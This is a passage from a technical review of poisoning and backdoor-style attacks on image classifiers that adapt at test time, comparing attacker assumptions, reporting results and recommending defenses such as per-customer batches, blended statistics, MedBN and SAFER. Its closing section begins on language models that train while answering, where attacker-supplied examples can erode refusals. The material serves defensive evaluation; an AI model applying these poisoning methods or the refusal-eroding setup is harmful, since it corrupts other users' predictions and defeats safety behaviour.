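Three papers published since the Distribution Invading Attack answer these questions differently. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol called Realistic Test-Time Data Poisoning. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Feature Collapse Attack, which needs no labels. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) targets only pictures that carry a mark the attacker has chosen.

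| Assumption | Distribution Invading Attack | Realistic poisoning | Feature Collapse Attack | Sample-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Known | Estimated from the original weights and the service's answers | Known; only the original weights in a second test | Only the original weights |
| Benign inputs | Seen | Not seen | Seen | Not seen |
| True labels | Of benign pictures, for some goals | Of the attacker's own pictures | None | None |
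| Usual share | 2.5% to 20% of the batch | 50% of the stream | 20% of the batch | 50% of the batch |
| Arrival | In the victims' batch | In batches between the benign ones | In the victims' batch | In the victims' batch |
| Largest change to a pixel | Any valid value | 30% of the range | 3% of the range | 6% of the range |
| Errors counted in | The same batch | Later batches | The same batch | The same batch |

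An attacker can also make the model fail without altering any pixels. *R.I.P.* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attacker who submits ordinary pictures whose labels they know, then resubmits the ones the model gets wrong. Many adaptation methods train on randomly altered copies of each input, which spreads the mistake to similar pictures. In a small simulation, the model gave nearly every input the same label, but only when the attacker resubmitted mistakes and the method used altered copies. Hoang and colleagues note that a user could cause the same failure by accident.

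Published comparisons of these assumptions aren't always reliable. Hoang and colleagues list TePA, Cong and colleagues' attack, as requiring the model's parameters, but the attacker never sees them. Nguyen and Nguyen list the Feature Collapse Attack as having no access to users' data, but it calculates its malicious images from the benign ones in the batch. A reviewer should take the assumptions from each attack's original description.

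### Dropping the strongest assumptions

Su and colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated the risk by letting the attacker read the current weights, see other people's inputs, or send every malicious picture before the first benign user arrives. Their attacker starts with the original model and learns everything else from the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs.

Keeping a model's current weights secret is a weak protection if the service returns full class probabilities, because an attacker can use them to train a surrogate. The surrogate begins as a copy of the original model, and after each malicious batch the attacker trains it to give the same probabilities as the service. Against Tent, an attack built on this surrogate raised the error on benign pictures to 73.9%, compared with 73.6% for one built on the real current weights. Against EATA, a method that trains only on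 inputs the model classifies with fairly high confidence, the error was 45.2% for an attack built on the surrogate, 52.3% for one built on the real weights, and 23.3% for one built on the unchanged original model.

The attack has to work on the victims' pictures without the attacker seeing them. Su and colleagues penalize malicious pictures whose internal feature statistics drift from those of ordinary pictures. In one of their attacks on Tent, this penalty raised the error from 20.2%, about the same as with no attack, to 54.1%.

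They use two attack objectives because adaptation methods differ in which inputs they learn from. The high-entropy objective pushes the model's probabilities for a malicious picture toward

$$Q_k=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k=y\\ \dfrac{1}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the picture's true class and $K$ is the number of classes. The model then rules out the right answer and can't decide among the others, which produces large and misleading training steps in Tent. Methods that skip uncertain inputs would ignore such a picture. The low-entropy objective therefore makes the model confidently wrong, and spreads the wrong answers evenly across classes because some methods give less weight to a class that comes up too often.

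Su and colleagues tested seven methods on images with the most severe damage. Their "attack success rate" is the error rate on benign images, which is nearly 20% for Tent even without an attacker. In the table, "older" gives the worse result from the Distribution Invading Attack and TePA, and "new" gives the worse result from Su and colleagues' own two objectives. They modified both older attacks to fit their protocol.

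| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | Older | New | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | Older | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | – | – | 46.2% | – | – |
| Tent | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 22.4% | 72.4% | 47.1% | 82.0% | 91.7% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 47.3% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 34.6% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 35.8% | 56.1% |
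| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% | 32.1% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 29.1% | 32.2% | 32.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the older attacks raised the error of five of the seven methods by less than 3 points. Su and colleagues base their claim that TTA methods are "more robust than previously believed" on results like these. The claim fits CoTTA, which updates a slow-moving average of its weights, and ROID, which keeps mixing the original weights back in. It doesn't fit Tent or RPL, whose errors under the new attacks were far higher than the frozen model's.

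The results on ImageNet-C were more reassuring overall. The frozen model misclassified about 82% of the images, and no attack raised any adapting model's error above 78%. But CoTTA was less robust there. An ordinary evasion attack concentrated in a short period raised its error from 62.5% to 72.4%, more than either purpose-built attack did.

The attacker in these tests supplies half of all inputs, which is a large share for a protocol called "realistic". When the attacker supplied a tenth of the inputs, the stronger objective for each method raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 20.7% to 39.2% for Tent, from 18.0% to 22.2% for EATA, and from 19.0% to 19.9% for SAR.

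### An attacker without labels

The indiscriminate form of the Distribution Invading Attack needs true labels, a requirement that Rifat and colleagues questioned. When they substituted the model's own predictions for the labels, the attack lost most of its effect. They attribute this to errors in the predictions, but about 80% of the predictions were correct on CIFAR-10-C, so this explanation seems incomplete.

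Their own attack uses the network's last internal layer, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster tightly around the class average, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average. Researchers call this neural collapse. An attacker who can run the model can find these clusters without any labels.

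The Feature Collapse Attack uses malicious images chosen to pull the features of the benign images in the batch away from the average of their predicted class, toward the average of the whole batch, and far from where they were before adaptation. The last of these mattered most. On CIFAR-10-C, when the model adapted only by recomputing its statistics, that part raised the error from 20.0% to 34.3%, and the full attack raised it to 38.9%.

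The results for Tent, with malicious pictures making up 20% of each batch, show how little the attack loses by doing without labels:

| Benchmark | No attack | Older attack, true labels | Older attack, predicted labels | Feature Collapse Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.7% | 33.6% | 20.7% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.4% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 42.3% | 50.7% | 45.1% | 50.6% |

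On CIFAR-10-C, an attacker who controlled 5% of the batch raised Tent's error to 24.8%, and controlling 40% raised it to 48.2%. With a 20% share, an attacker who knew only the model's original weights raised the error to 36.0%, about 2 points lower than with the current weights. The attacker still has to see the benign images before the model processes them, so the attack suits the malicious insider that Rifat and colleagues have in mind much better than an outside customer.

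### Why the two conclusions differ

The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the abstracts. Rifat and colleagues also conclude that many methods are more robust than people thought when the attacker has no labels, though they then present an attack that overcomes that robustness. Su and colleagues' attack harmed Tent more than the Feature Collapse Attack did. The results differ in their pattern across methods, which is easiest to see when the attacker's share of the inputs is the same. The figures below are increases in error on CIFAR-10-C, in percentage points, when the attacker supplies 20% of the inputs. The middle column shows Su and colleagues' attacks, using the stronger objective for each method.

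| Method | Malicious inputs in separate batches | Malicious inputs in the victims' batch |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics only | Not tested | 18.9 |
| Tent | 41.8 | 18.2 |
| EATA | 10.5 | 17.1 |
| SAR | 2.4 | 17.6 |

When attacker and victims share a batch, the attack harms all the methods about equally, including one that never trains. The harm must therefore come mainly through the shared batch normalization statistics, which all of these methods recompute. EATA and SAR restrict what the model learns, but that doesn't protect a victim whose image the model has already normalized together with the attacker's. When the malicious inputs arrive in separate batches, they can do harm only through training, so a careful update rule makes a big difference.

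The choice of methods also contributes. CoTTA and ROID did best in Su and colleagues' tests, but Rifat and colleagues didn't include them. They may not do as well against an attacker whose inputs are in the same batch.

Labels can't explain the gap, because the Feature Collapse Attack doesn't use them and Su and colleagues' attacker has them for the pictures that matter. Knowledge of the weights explains little, since both attacks worked nearly as well or somewhat less well without the current weights. The differences in the attacker's share and the limit on pixel changes should have produced the opposite gap, because Su and colleagues gave their attacker more than twice the share and almost ten times the pixel change. They still found some methods hard to harm. The networks and the severity of the image damage also differed, and no experiment rules them out as a partial cause.

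An operator who combines strangers' inputs in one batch needs to measure errors in the attacked batch, because a wrong label affects a user whether or not the model learned anything from the attack. Su and colleagues think this measurement overstates the risk, because the attacker can fit the malicious pictures to that one batch without corrupting the adaptation process. That is a fair point about what the model learns.

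### Attacks that spare most users

An operator has no true labels for live inputs but can still count how often the model predicts each label. If an attack makes the model label all stop signs "speed limit", the count for "speed limit" jumps. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their attack to avoid such a jump. Only pictures with a trigger, such as a patch or a faint wave pattern, should get the attacker's label, and all other predictions should stay the same.

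This attack resembles a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker usually plants by tampering with a model's training, but in this case the model is clean until the malicious inputs arrive. The attacker doesn't need to see the victims' pictures. They might, for instance, put a sticker on an object that other people will photograph.

The attacker prepares by rehearsing on the original model. They repeatedly divide their own pictures at random into stand-in victims with the trigger, helper pictures whose pixels they can adjust, and stand-ins for benign users. They adjust the helpers until the stand-in victims get the target label. A second loss discourages side effects:

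$$L_{stealth}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{clean}(B)\,\|\,p_{attacked}(B)\big)$$

$B$ is the group of benign stand-ins, and $p_{clean}$ and $p_{attacked}$ are the model's predictions for it without and with the attack. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the loss is zero if the attack does not change these predictions. Training the helpers on many random divisions helps them work on pictures the attacker has never seen. The helpers act through the shared statistics, so they must be in the same batch as the victims.

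The attack's success and stealth objectives conflicted at 99.9% of the steps. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, ignoring stealth gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 87.4% across the adaptation methods, while adding the success and stealth losses together cut it to 37.7%. Nguyen and Nguyen keep each step close to the one that best serves the attack and let the stealth loss change it only slightly, which gave 91.0%.

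Across five adaptation methods and two triggers, the ASR ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, triggered pictures got the target label less than 4% of the time. In these tests, the attacker again supplied half the batch. The average ASR fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%.

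The evidence for stealth is mixed. On CIFAR-10-C, the distribution of predicted labels stayed much closer to normal than under the older attacks, with a KL divergence of 0.006 compared with more than 0.03. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how much the attack changed the consistency of predictions between a picture and a slightly altered copy. An unattacked model would score 0 on this measure, and the attack scored 20.2 with the stealth loss and 20.1 without it. A monitor that compares such copies might therefore detect the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen report distances like these, but not how often a real detector would catch the attack or at what false positive rate.

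### A test protocol

The following steps assume that the tester can run a copy of the service, including its batching and reset rules.

1. **Match the attacker to the deployment.** Answer the seven questions for the real service. If strangers can share a batch, test malicious inputs both in the victims' batch and in separate batches. If customers have their own batches but share updated parameters, the separate-batch test is the relevant one. Include an attacker who only resubmits unaltered pictures that the model got wrong.

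2. **Run the baselines.** Feed the same benign inputs, in the same order, to a frozen model and to an adapting model with no attacker. Then add a run in which the attacker's pictures are present but unaltered, to separate the effect of the attack from that of extra traffic. Su and colleagues' results for Tent on CIFAR-100-C show why this matters. Without an attack, Tent's error was 60.3%, well above the frozen model's 46.2%, and one older kind of poisoned picture lowered it to 33.9%.

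   The baselines also show how much attack an operator could tolerate before freezing the model becomes the better choice on average. If the operator resets the model after each attack, the break-even share of time under attack is

   $$q^*=\frac{e_{frozen}-e_{clean}}{e_{attack}-e_{clean}}$$

   where each $e$ is an error rate on benign inputs. For Tent on CIFAR-10-C, with half the inputs malicious, this is (43.8 − 19.7)/(73.9 − 19.7), or about 44% of the time. A $q^*$ above 1 means that adapting is better even under constant attack. The formula doesn't cover targeted attacks, which barely move the average.

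3. **Vary the attacker's share.** Test at least 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and work out which of these a real customer could reach. Suppose a service allows each account 20 pictures a second. At a busy hour with 2,000 pictures a second, one account supplies 1% of the traffic. If total traffic falls to 100 a second at night, the same account supplies 20%. Someone with ten accounts could supply much more.

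4. **Keep measuring after the attack.** Record errors on benign inputs in the attacked batch, then send clean batches to both the attacked model and its unattacked twin until their errors meet or the service would reset. Report errors for each class as well as the average, and check whether the model has stopped predicting any class. Run targeted trials too, including some with a trigger on a few benign pictures.

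5. **Let the attacker study the defense.** First confirm that the attack works on the undefended system, then give the attacker the defense's full design and let them change the attack.

Researchers learned that the last step was necessary from defenses that adapt at test time to resist evasion. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of them with attackers who knew how the defense worked. The original evaluations had overstated the accuracy of all nine under attack. One defense's accuracy fell from the reported 51.0% to 3.7%, and four defenses weakened a model that was already robust. In one of the original evaluations, the testers had computed attacks on the frozen model and passed them to the adaptive one. Their tool returned the original picture whenever it found no successful attack, so most of the pictures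 meant as attacks were clean. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, likewise used attacks designed for the retraining to break earlier defenses that retrain on test inputs.

In recent experiments by Nguyen and Nguyen, their attack with the wave trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 13.6% against CoTTA, which looks like a successful defense. They then applied ordinary blurs, crops and flips to the malicious pictures, without optimizing the attack against CoTTA's averaging, and the ASR rose to 41.4%.

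## Protecting a model that adapts to its incoming data

An operator can protect an adaptive classifier by sharing less between users or by making the shared parts harder to corrupt. Sharing less is safer because it works whatever the attacker sends, whereas a safeguard on shared data must withstand attackers who study it. The options below are ordered from most to least restrictive.

### Don't adapt

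Freezing the model prevents every attack that works through adaptation, because no input can then affect anyone else's prediction. An attacker can still use evasion on their own inputs.

Freezing the model reduces its accuracy when the data shift. Wu and colleagues found that all six adaptation methods they tested beat the frozen model on images with artificial damage of medium severity. The gain in accuracy was more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 10 on CIFAR-100-C and 12 on ImageNet-C.

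The gain can be much smaller for other kinds of shift. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, used three collections that each contain four styles or sources of picture, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained a model on three of the four and tested it on the fourth. With Tent, accuracy averaged over the four choices rose from 80.1% to 85.4% on PACS and from 62.6% to 63.2% on OfficeHome, but fell from 75.3% to 72.2% on VLCS. An operator with data like OfficeHome or VLCS would be accepting a security risk for almost no gain in accuracy, or for a loss.

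The first step is therefore to label a sample of pictures from the real deployment and compare the accuracy of the frozen model and the adapting one on it. The sample has to be fairly large, because even with 500 pictures and an accuracy near 80%, each model's measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

If conditions have changed only once, for instance because of a new camera, the operator can recompute the batch normalization statistics from pictures it took itself and then freeze the model again. Strangers can't influence such a model, but it can't adapt to later changes. Freezing the statistics while still training the scales and shifts is a poor compromise. When Wu and colleagues tried this, accuracy dropped by roughly 15% to 50%.

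### Adapt to each input alone

Some methods make several altered copies of one picture and adjust the model to predict them consistently and confidently. Others use an image generator to make the picture look more like the training data. In both cases, each prediction depends on a single input, so an attacker can't influence it by adding malicious inputs to a batch.

Adapting to one input at a time isolates inputs from each other only if the model discards each change before the next input arrives. DUA, one of the methods that Cong and colleagues attacked, takes one picture at a time but keeps a running average of the statistics, and ten pictures of noise were enough to damage it.

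These methods are usually somewhat less accurate than batched ones, because a batch contains more information about how the data have shifted. They also need more computing time, since the model has to process every copy and may take a training step for every picture.

### Keep customers in separate batches

An operator can also let the model adapt to each batch but never put different customers' data in the same batch. This prevents one customer from using the Distribution Invading Attack against another, because the attacker's pictures no longer affect the statistics used to rescale the victim's.

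The separation must cover the trained parameters too. If all customers' batches update the same scales and shifts, the attack of Su and colleagues still applies, because it works even when the attacker and the victim submit separate batches. Keeping a copy of the trained parameters for each customer takes little memory with Tent, which trains less than 1% of the model's parameters. Averaging the copies later to share what they learned would again let an attacker affect other customers' models, as the federated attacks showed.

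The main drawback is smaller batches. If each picture contributes one independent value with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ pictures has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.07$\sigma$ for 200 pictures and 0.32$\sigma$ for 10, so a customer who sends few pictures gets noisier predictions. Waiting for a full batch avoids the extra noise but delays the answer, by more than three minutes for 200 pictures arriving at one a second.

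A single customer's pictures may also resemble each other too much. If a quarry sent only photographs of trucks, the resulting statistics would reflect trucks as well as dust. Koziak and Guo cite earlier work in which standard adaptation failed on streams whose neighboring inputs were related.

Separation also does not protect a customer from its own users. A company that sorts pictures uploaded by the public still puts strangers' pictures in the same batch, so it needs either single-input adaptation or the safeguards below.

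### Blend in the training statistics

Attackers can't touch the statistics stored during training. Wu and colleagues therefore mix them with the statistics of the test batch:

$$\bar{\mu}=\tau\mu_s+(1-\tau)\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=\tau\sigma_s^2+(1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

where $s$ marks the stored values, $t$ marks the test batch and $\tau$ is a number from 0 to 1. At $\tau=1$ the layer ignores the batch, and at $\tau=0$ it ignores the stored values. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two ends, but the formula and the appendix agree with this reading.)

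In the earlier twenty-value example, the attacker's value of 20 moved the mean from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 4.47. If the stored mean is 0, the stored variance is 1, and $\tau=0.6$, the blended mean is 0.4 and the blended standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6\times 1+0.4\times 19.95}\approx 2.93$. A benign value of 1 then becomes 0.20, whereas the unprotected layer turned it into 0.

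The same formula shows how much blending weakens the correction for honest shift. If fog moves every honest value up by 3, a layer that uses only the test batch subtracts the whole 3, while the blended layer subtracts 1.2 and leaves 1.8 uncorrected. The attacker's influence on the mean and the correction for honest shift both scale with $1-\tau$, so raising $\tau$ weakens them equally. In practice, the weaker correction didn't offset the added protection, since accuracy on ImageNet-C began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6.

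Wu and colleagues also found that their attack mainly disturbs the later layers, so their second countermeasure uses only stored statistics in the last few normalization layers and blended statistics in the rest. With 10% of the batch malicious, doing this in the last eight layers cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about 40 points. Extending it to the last sixteen lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The two countermeasures together roughly halved the ASR from nearly 100%, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

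A third countermeasure is adversarial training, which trains the base model on inputs altered to mislead it and makes it less sensitive to disturbed statistics. With 8 malicious images in a batch of 200, adversarial training lowered the attack success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80 percentage points. With 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The adversarially trained models were about as accurate as the standard one on corrupted ImageNet images as long as they adapted, but they were less accurate on CIFAR-100-C.

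### Average the statistics over time

Another safeguard starts from the stored statistics and keeps a running average, as DUA does, but updates it from whole batches. Each update weights the old average by $\alpha$ and the new batch by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.8$, a malicious batch contributes a fifth of the mean used for its own predictions, and the average still follows a lasting change in the data.

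The drawback is that a malicious batch also affects later batches. It contributes 16% to the next mean, 13% to the one after, and about 10% to the third. Users who never shared a batch with the attacker are therefore slightly affected, which would not happen if the statistics were recomputed from scratch for each batch.

### Replace the mean with a median

A median depends on the order of the values and not on how extreme they are. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, use it as the center of each channel:

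$$\eta=\mathrm{med}\{z\},\qquad \rho^2=\mathrm{mean}\{(z-\eta)^2\},\qquad \hat{z}=\frac{z-\eta}{\sqrt{\rho^2+\epsilon}}$$

The set $\{z\}$ contains the channel's values at every position in every picture of the batch. Their median is the smallest value that has at least half of the values strictly below it. The method needs no retraining and works with any adaptation method that recomputes batch normalization statistics.

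Only the center is a median. The spread $\rho$ still comes from a mean of squares, which matters in the twenty-value example. With twenty different values, the median is the eleventh smallest. The attacker's 20 is the largest, so the center is a benign value, and we can take it to be 0. The spread is then

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{19\times 1+20^2}{20}}=\sqrt{20.95}\approx 4.58$$

which is slightly larger than the ordinary standard deviation of 4.47.

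| Benign value | No attack | Attack, mean | Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

With the median, positive values stay positive, so in a network that sets negative values to zero, this channel is active for the same pictures as before the attack. But the values still shrink to less than a quarter of their size. In the earlier example, the next layer computed twice this channel minus another, and a user's picture gave 1 in both. The result was 1 without the attack and −1 with it. Using the median under the same attack gives 2 × 0.22 − 1 = −0.56, which still has the wrong sign.

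Real networks did better than this example suggests. Park and colleagues measured the statistics with and without malicious inputs and found that in deeper layers both the center and the spread moved less with MedBN. The network's internal representations of malicious images also stayed closer to those of benign ones. This is probably because each protected layer passes a smaller disturbance to the next.

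### How the safeguards compare

Park and colleagues attacked all these versions of the statistics with the Distribution Invading Attack, using batches of 200 of the most severely damaged pictures. The attacker controlled 20% of each batch on the CIFAR benchmarks and 10% on ImageNet-C. "Blend" in the table is Wu and colleagues' countermeasure, and "running" is the running average with $\alpha=0.8$.

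| Benchmark and attack | Batch mean | Blend | Running | Median | Running and median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, targeted ASR | 83.9% | 33.9% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, targeted ASR | 91.8% | 16.6% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-C, targeted ASR | 97.8% | 32.2% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, error on benign pictures | 31.0% | 28.0% | 21.7% | 22.3% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, error on benign pictures | 59.8% | 55.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 43.4% |
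| ImageNet-C, error on benign pictures | 81.5% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 70.2% |

The last three rows are for the indiscriminate attack. Without an attack, replacing the mean with the median raised the error slightly on the two small benchmarks, from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The increase was larger on ImageNet-C, from 66.6% to 69.6%, but the median also stopped nearly all of the attack on that benchmark.

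The running average did slightly better than the median against both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10-C and against the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-100-C. Combining the running average and the median gave the best result in five of the six rows, so an operator who must mix strangers' data in one batch has good reason to try the combination first.

Those figures are for an attack on a single batch. When Park and colleagues put malicious inputs in every CIFAR-10-C batch, the indiscriminate attack raised the running average's error from 21.7% to 28.8%. It raised Tent's error from 28.1% to more than 35% with the mean, and from 20.3% to more than 25% with the median.

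The median also worked for segmenting street scenes, where a model labels every pixel. When one picture in a batch of three was malicious, a targeted attack on a chosen pixel succeeded 69% of the time with the mean and never with the median. Without an attack, using the median instead of the mean lowered the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions from 25.4% to 24.2%.

### When the median fails

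Park and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls less than half of the values can't move the median outside the range of the benign ones, but this bound is loose. If a share $s$ of the values is malicious and all of them lie above the benign values, the median rises to the $0.5/(1-s)$ quantile of the benign values. The second column below gives this shift in standard deviations for normally distributed benign values. The remaining columns give results on CIFAR-10-C.

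| Malicious share | Largest shift of the median | Targeted ASR, mean | Targeted ASR, median | Error under indiscriminate attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% | 34.2% |

The protection weakens steadily well before the attacker controls half the batch. On CIFAR-100-C, the targeted attack's success rate stayed below 5% even when the attacker controlled 40% of the batch, but the indiscriminate attack still raised the error rate to 61%. Capping how many inputs one account can place in a batch helps, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the cap.

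Small batches also weaken the median. With about 20% of inputs malicious, the targeted attack success rate on CIFAR-10-C stayed near 20% for batches of 32 to 200 images and rose to 29% for batches of 16. On CIFAR-100-C it rose from 2.8% at 200 to 12.7% at 16. The error under the indiscriminate attack rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, but the attack explains only part of that increase because small batches also make ordinary predictions worse.

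The median can also work poorly on honest data. Suppose twelve foggy pictures produce values near 0 and eight clear ones produce values near 5. The mean is about 2, but the median is near 0, so the layer centers on the foggy majority. The median discounts an honest minority just as it would an attacker's inputs. Skewed channels are another problem, because their median differs from their mean and the network was trained with means. Koziak and Guo's results suggest that the loss of accuracy grows when the whole style of the pictures changes. With Tent and no attack, switching to the median lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 67.6% on OfficeHome's product pictures and from 78.3% to 75.4% on PACS sketches.

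Using a median for the spread as well closes the gap in the twenty-value example, but it raises the error too much. Park and colleagues replaced $\rho$ with the median distance from the center. The targeted ASR on CIFAR-10-C fell from 19.2% to 2.9%, but the error without an attack rose from 15.2% to 18.4%, and on ImageNet-C it rose from 69.6% to 85.1%. Under an indiscriminate attack, this version made more errors than ordinary MedBN on all three benchmarks. Scale may explain part of the increase, because the median distance for bell-shaped values is about two thirds of the standard deviation, and their formula doesn't correct for this.

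### What the attacker knew about MedBN

The attacker in these tests had access to the model, the whole batch, the true labels and the defense, and computed the malicious pictures using the median. This is a much better test than using pictures made for an undefended model, but a harder one is possible. The attack follows gradients, and a small change to a malicious value usually doesn't change the median, so the gradients give the attacker little information about how to move it. The attacker also took 100 optimization steps, compared with 500 in Wu and colleagues' main experiments.

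Park and colleagues also tested an attack designed to get around MedBN. It penalizes any difference between the median of the malicious inputs and the median of the benign ones. Against Tent with MedBN, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. Against Tent without MedBN, it succeeded 31.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the standard attack. Because the penalty weakens the attack even on an undefended model, the lower success rate against MedBN is little evidence that the defense works. A better test would replace the median with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, run for more steps, and try several starting points.

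### Limit what the model learns

The safeguards so far protect the shared statistics. Methods that train on incoming data also need protection against malicious updates, which can arrive in earlier batches.

Filters leave some inputs out of the training step, usually those with high entropy or low confidence. Park and colleagues found that the pictures made by their attack tend to have low entropy, so they look like good training material. When 20% of the inputs in a batch were malicious, at least 15% of those that passed the filters were malicious. Filtering also happens too late to protect the other inputs in the same batch, because the malicious pictures have already affected the batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, the targeted attack success rate was 75.1% against ETA, which adds an entropy filter to Tent, and 72.4% against Tent itself. Protecting the statistics would require removing suspicious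 pictures and running the rest of the batch again.

Filtering helped when the attacker could act only through training. Su and colleagues list it as one of four practices that improve robustness in their protocol. The other three are training on altered copies of inputs, averaging the weights over time, and resetting randomly chosen parameters to their original values.

Weight averaging keeps a slow copy of the model beside the one that trains:

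$$\theta_{slow}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{slow}+(1-m)\,\theta$$

With $m=0.99$, a harmful change enters the slow copy at a hundredth of its size. It keeps growing there only if the attacker can keep the fast copy corrupted. CoTTA and ROID, which rely on averages of this kind, held up best in Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C and were no less accurate than Tent. They are not a sufficient safeguard on their own, though, because averaging the weights doesn't protect the shared statistics that Nguyen and Nguyen's attack used against CoTTA.

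Random restoration gradually undoes both harmful and useful changes. If each parameter has a 1% chance of being restored at each step, about half of any change remains after 69 steps.

A full reset removes all of the model's updates at once. Waiting for clean traffic isn't enough, since Tent did not recover in the time that Cong and colleagues tested. If the operator resets every 50 batches, no harmful update can last longer than that, but the model has to relearn the current conditions each time. The operator should reset to the original model or to a later version that passed a test on labeled pictures, because a version saved automatically from live traffic may already contain harmful updates. Resetting does not stop an attack that works through the statistics of the current batch.

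The reset schedule should match how the method learns. DUA is easiest to damage just after it starts, so frequent full resets would give an attacker repeated chances. Blending or freezing the statistics for the first few batches would reduce that risk, but the model would be somewhat less accurate while it adjusts.

### Pool predictions from altered copies

Koziak and Guo's defense, SAFER, also changes the prediction that the model trains on. It makes four altered copies of each picture, each with some blur or another filter that weakens fine patterns, and runs them through the model with the original. It then scores each of the five versions by how well its internal features correlate with those of the other four, drops the version with the lowest score, and averages the remaining predictions:

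$$\bar{p}=\sum_v w_v\,p_v,\qquad w_v\propto\max(r_v,0)$$

Here $r_v$ is the agreement score of version $v$, and the dropped version gets a weight of zero. The adaptation method then takes its usual training step, using $\bar{p}$ in place of the prediction for the original picture. The idea is that a faint malicious pattern survives mainly in the original, which then disagrees with its blurred copies.

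With Tent on PACS, SAFER raised accuracy from 27.8% to 79.8% when every picture in the stream was malicious, and lowered it from 85.4% to 84.6% when none was. These figures measure something different from MedBN's. The attacker altered pictures so that the model would misclassify those same pictures, and a stream made up entirely of malicious pictures has no benign users to protect. When half the pictures were malicious, SAFER raised accuracy from 53.1% to 80.8%, but that score combines altered and unaltered pictures. Tent with MedBN did no better than plain Tent on the fully malicious stream, as one would expect when the median is taken without any values from unaltered pictures.

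Most of the gain is available with less computing. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before adapting gave 75.8% on the fully malicious stream and 84.6% on the clean one. A plain average over SAFER's copies gave 76.8% and 84.3%. SAFER's scoring rule adds only 3 or 4 points, and SAFER needs about five times as much computing as plain Tent. Using two altered copies gives most of the benefit with about three times as much computing as Tent.

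The loss in clean accuracy depends on the data. Adding SAFER lowered Tent's average accuracy over the four test domains from 72.2% to 69.4% on VLCS and from 63.2% to 59.5% on OfficeHome. With SAFER, Tent was less accurate than the frozen model on both datasets. A second version, SAFER-A, gives the original picture more weight when it agrees with its copies. On PACS paintings, SAFER-A recovered 2.5 points of clean accuracy, but its accuracy on the fully malicious stream was 48.4%, compared with 71.7% for the default version.

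SAFER also adds a new link between users, because it computes the agreement scores from the whole batch and applies the same weights to every user's pictures. An attacker's pictures could in principle influence which version of a benign user's picture the system drops.

In the main tests, the attacker prepared pictures on a separate model without accounting for SAFER. Koziak and Guo then tested an attacker who accounted for it by averaging over randomly altered copies, like SAFER's own, to compute each change. On PACS paintings, accuracy fell from about 80% to between 13% and 18% when the attacker used one copy per step, and to 6% or 7% with eight. Plain averaging and SAFER-A failed in almost the same way, so the weakness comes from relying on random alterations, not from how the system weights them.

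## Language models that train while they answer

When a classifier adapts to bad data, it gives wrong labels. A language model can also stop refusing harmful requests, because the update changes the parameters that its refusals depend on.

How far the harm spreads depends on whether the service discards the update after one answer, keeps it for the whole conversation, or saves it in a model shared with later users.

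### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli and colleagues studied test-time training (TTT) with the usual reset after each answer. The attacker is the requester, who wants an answer the original model would refuse to give. The three threat models differ in what the requester controls. In the table, $x$ is the request, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an example request and the start of its answer, and $a$ is the start of an answer to $x$ itself.

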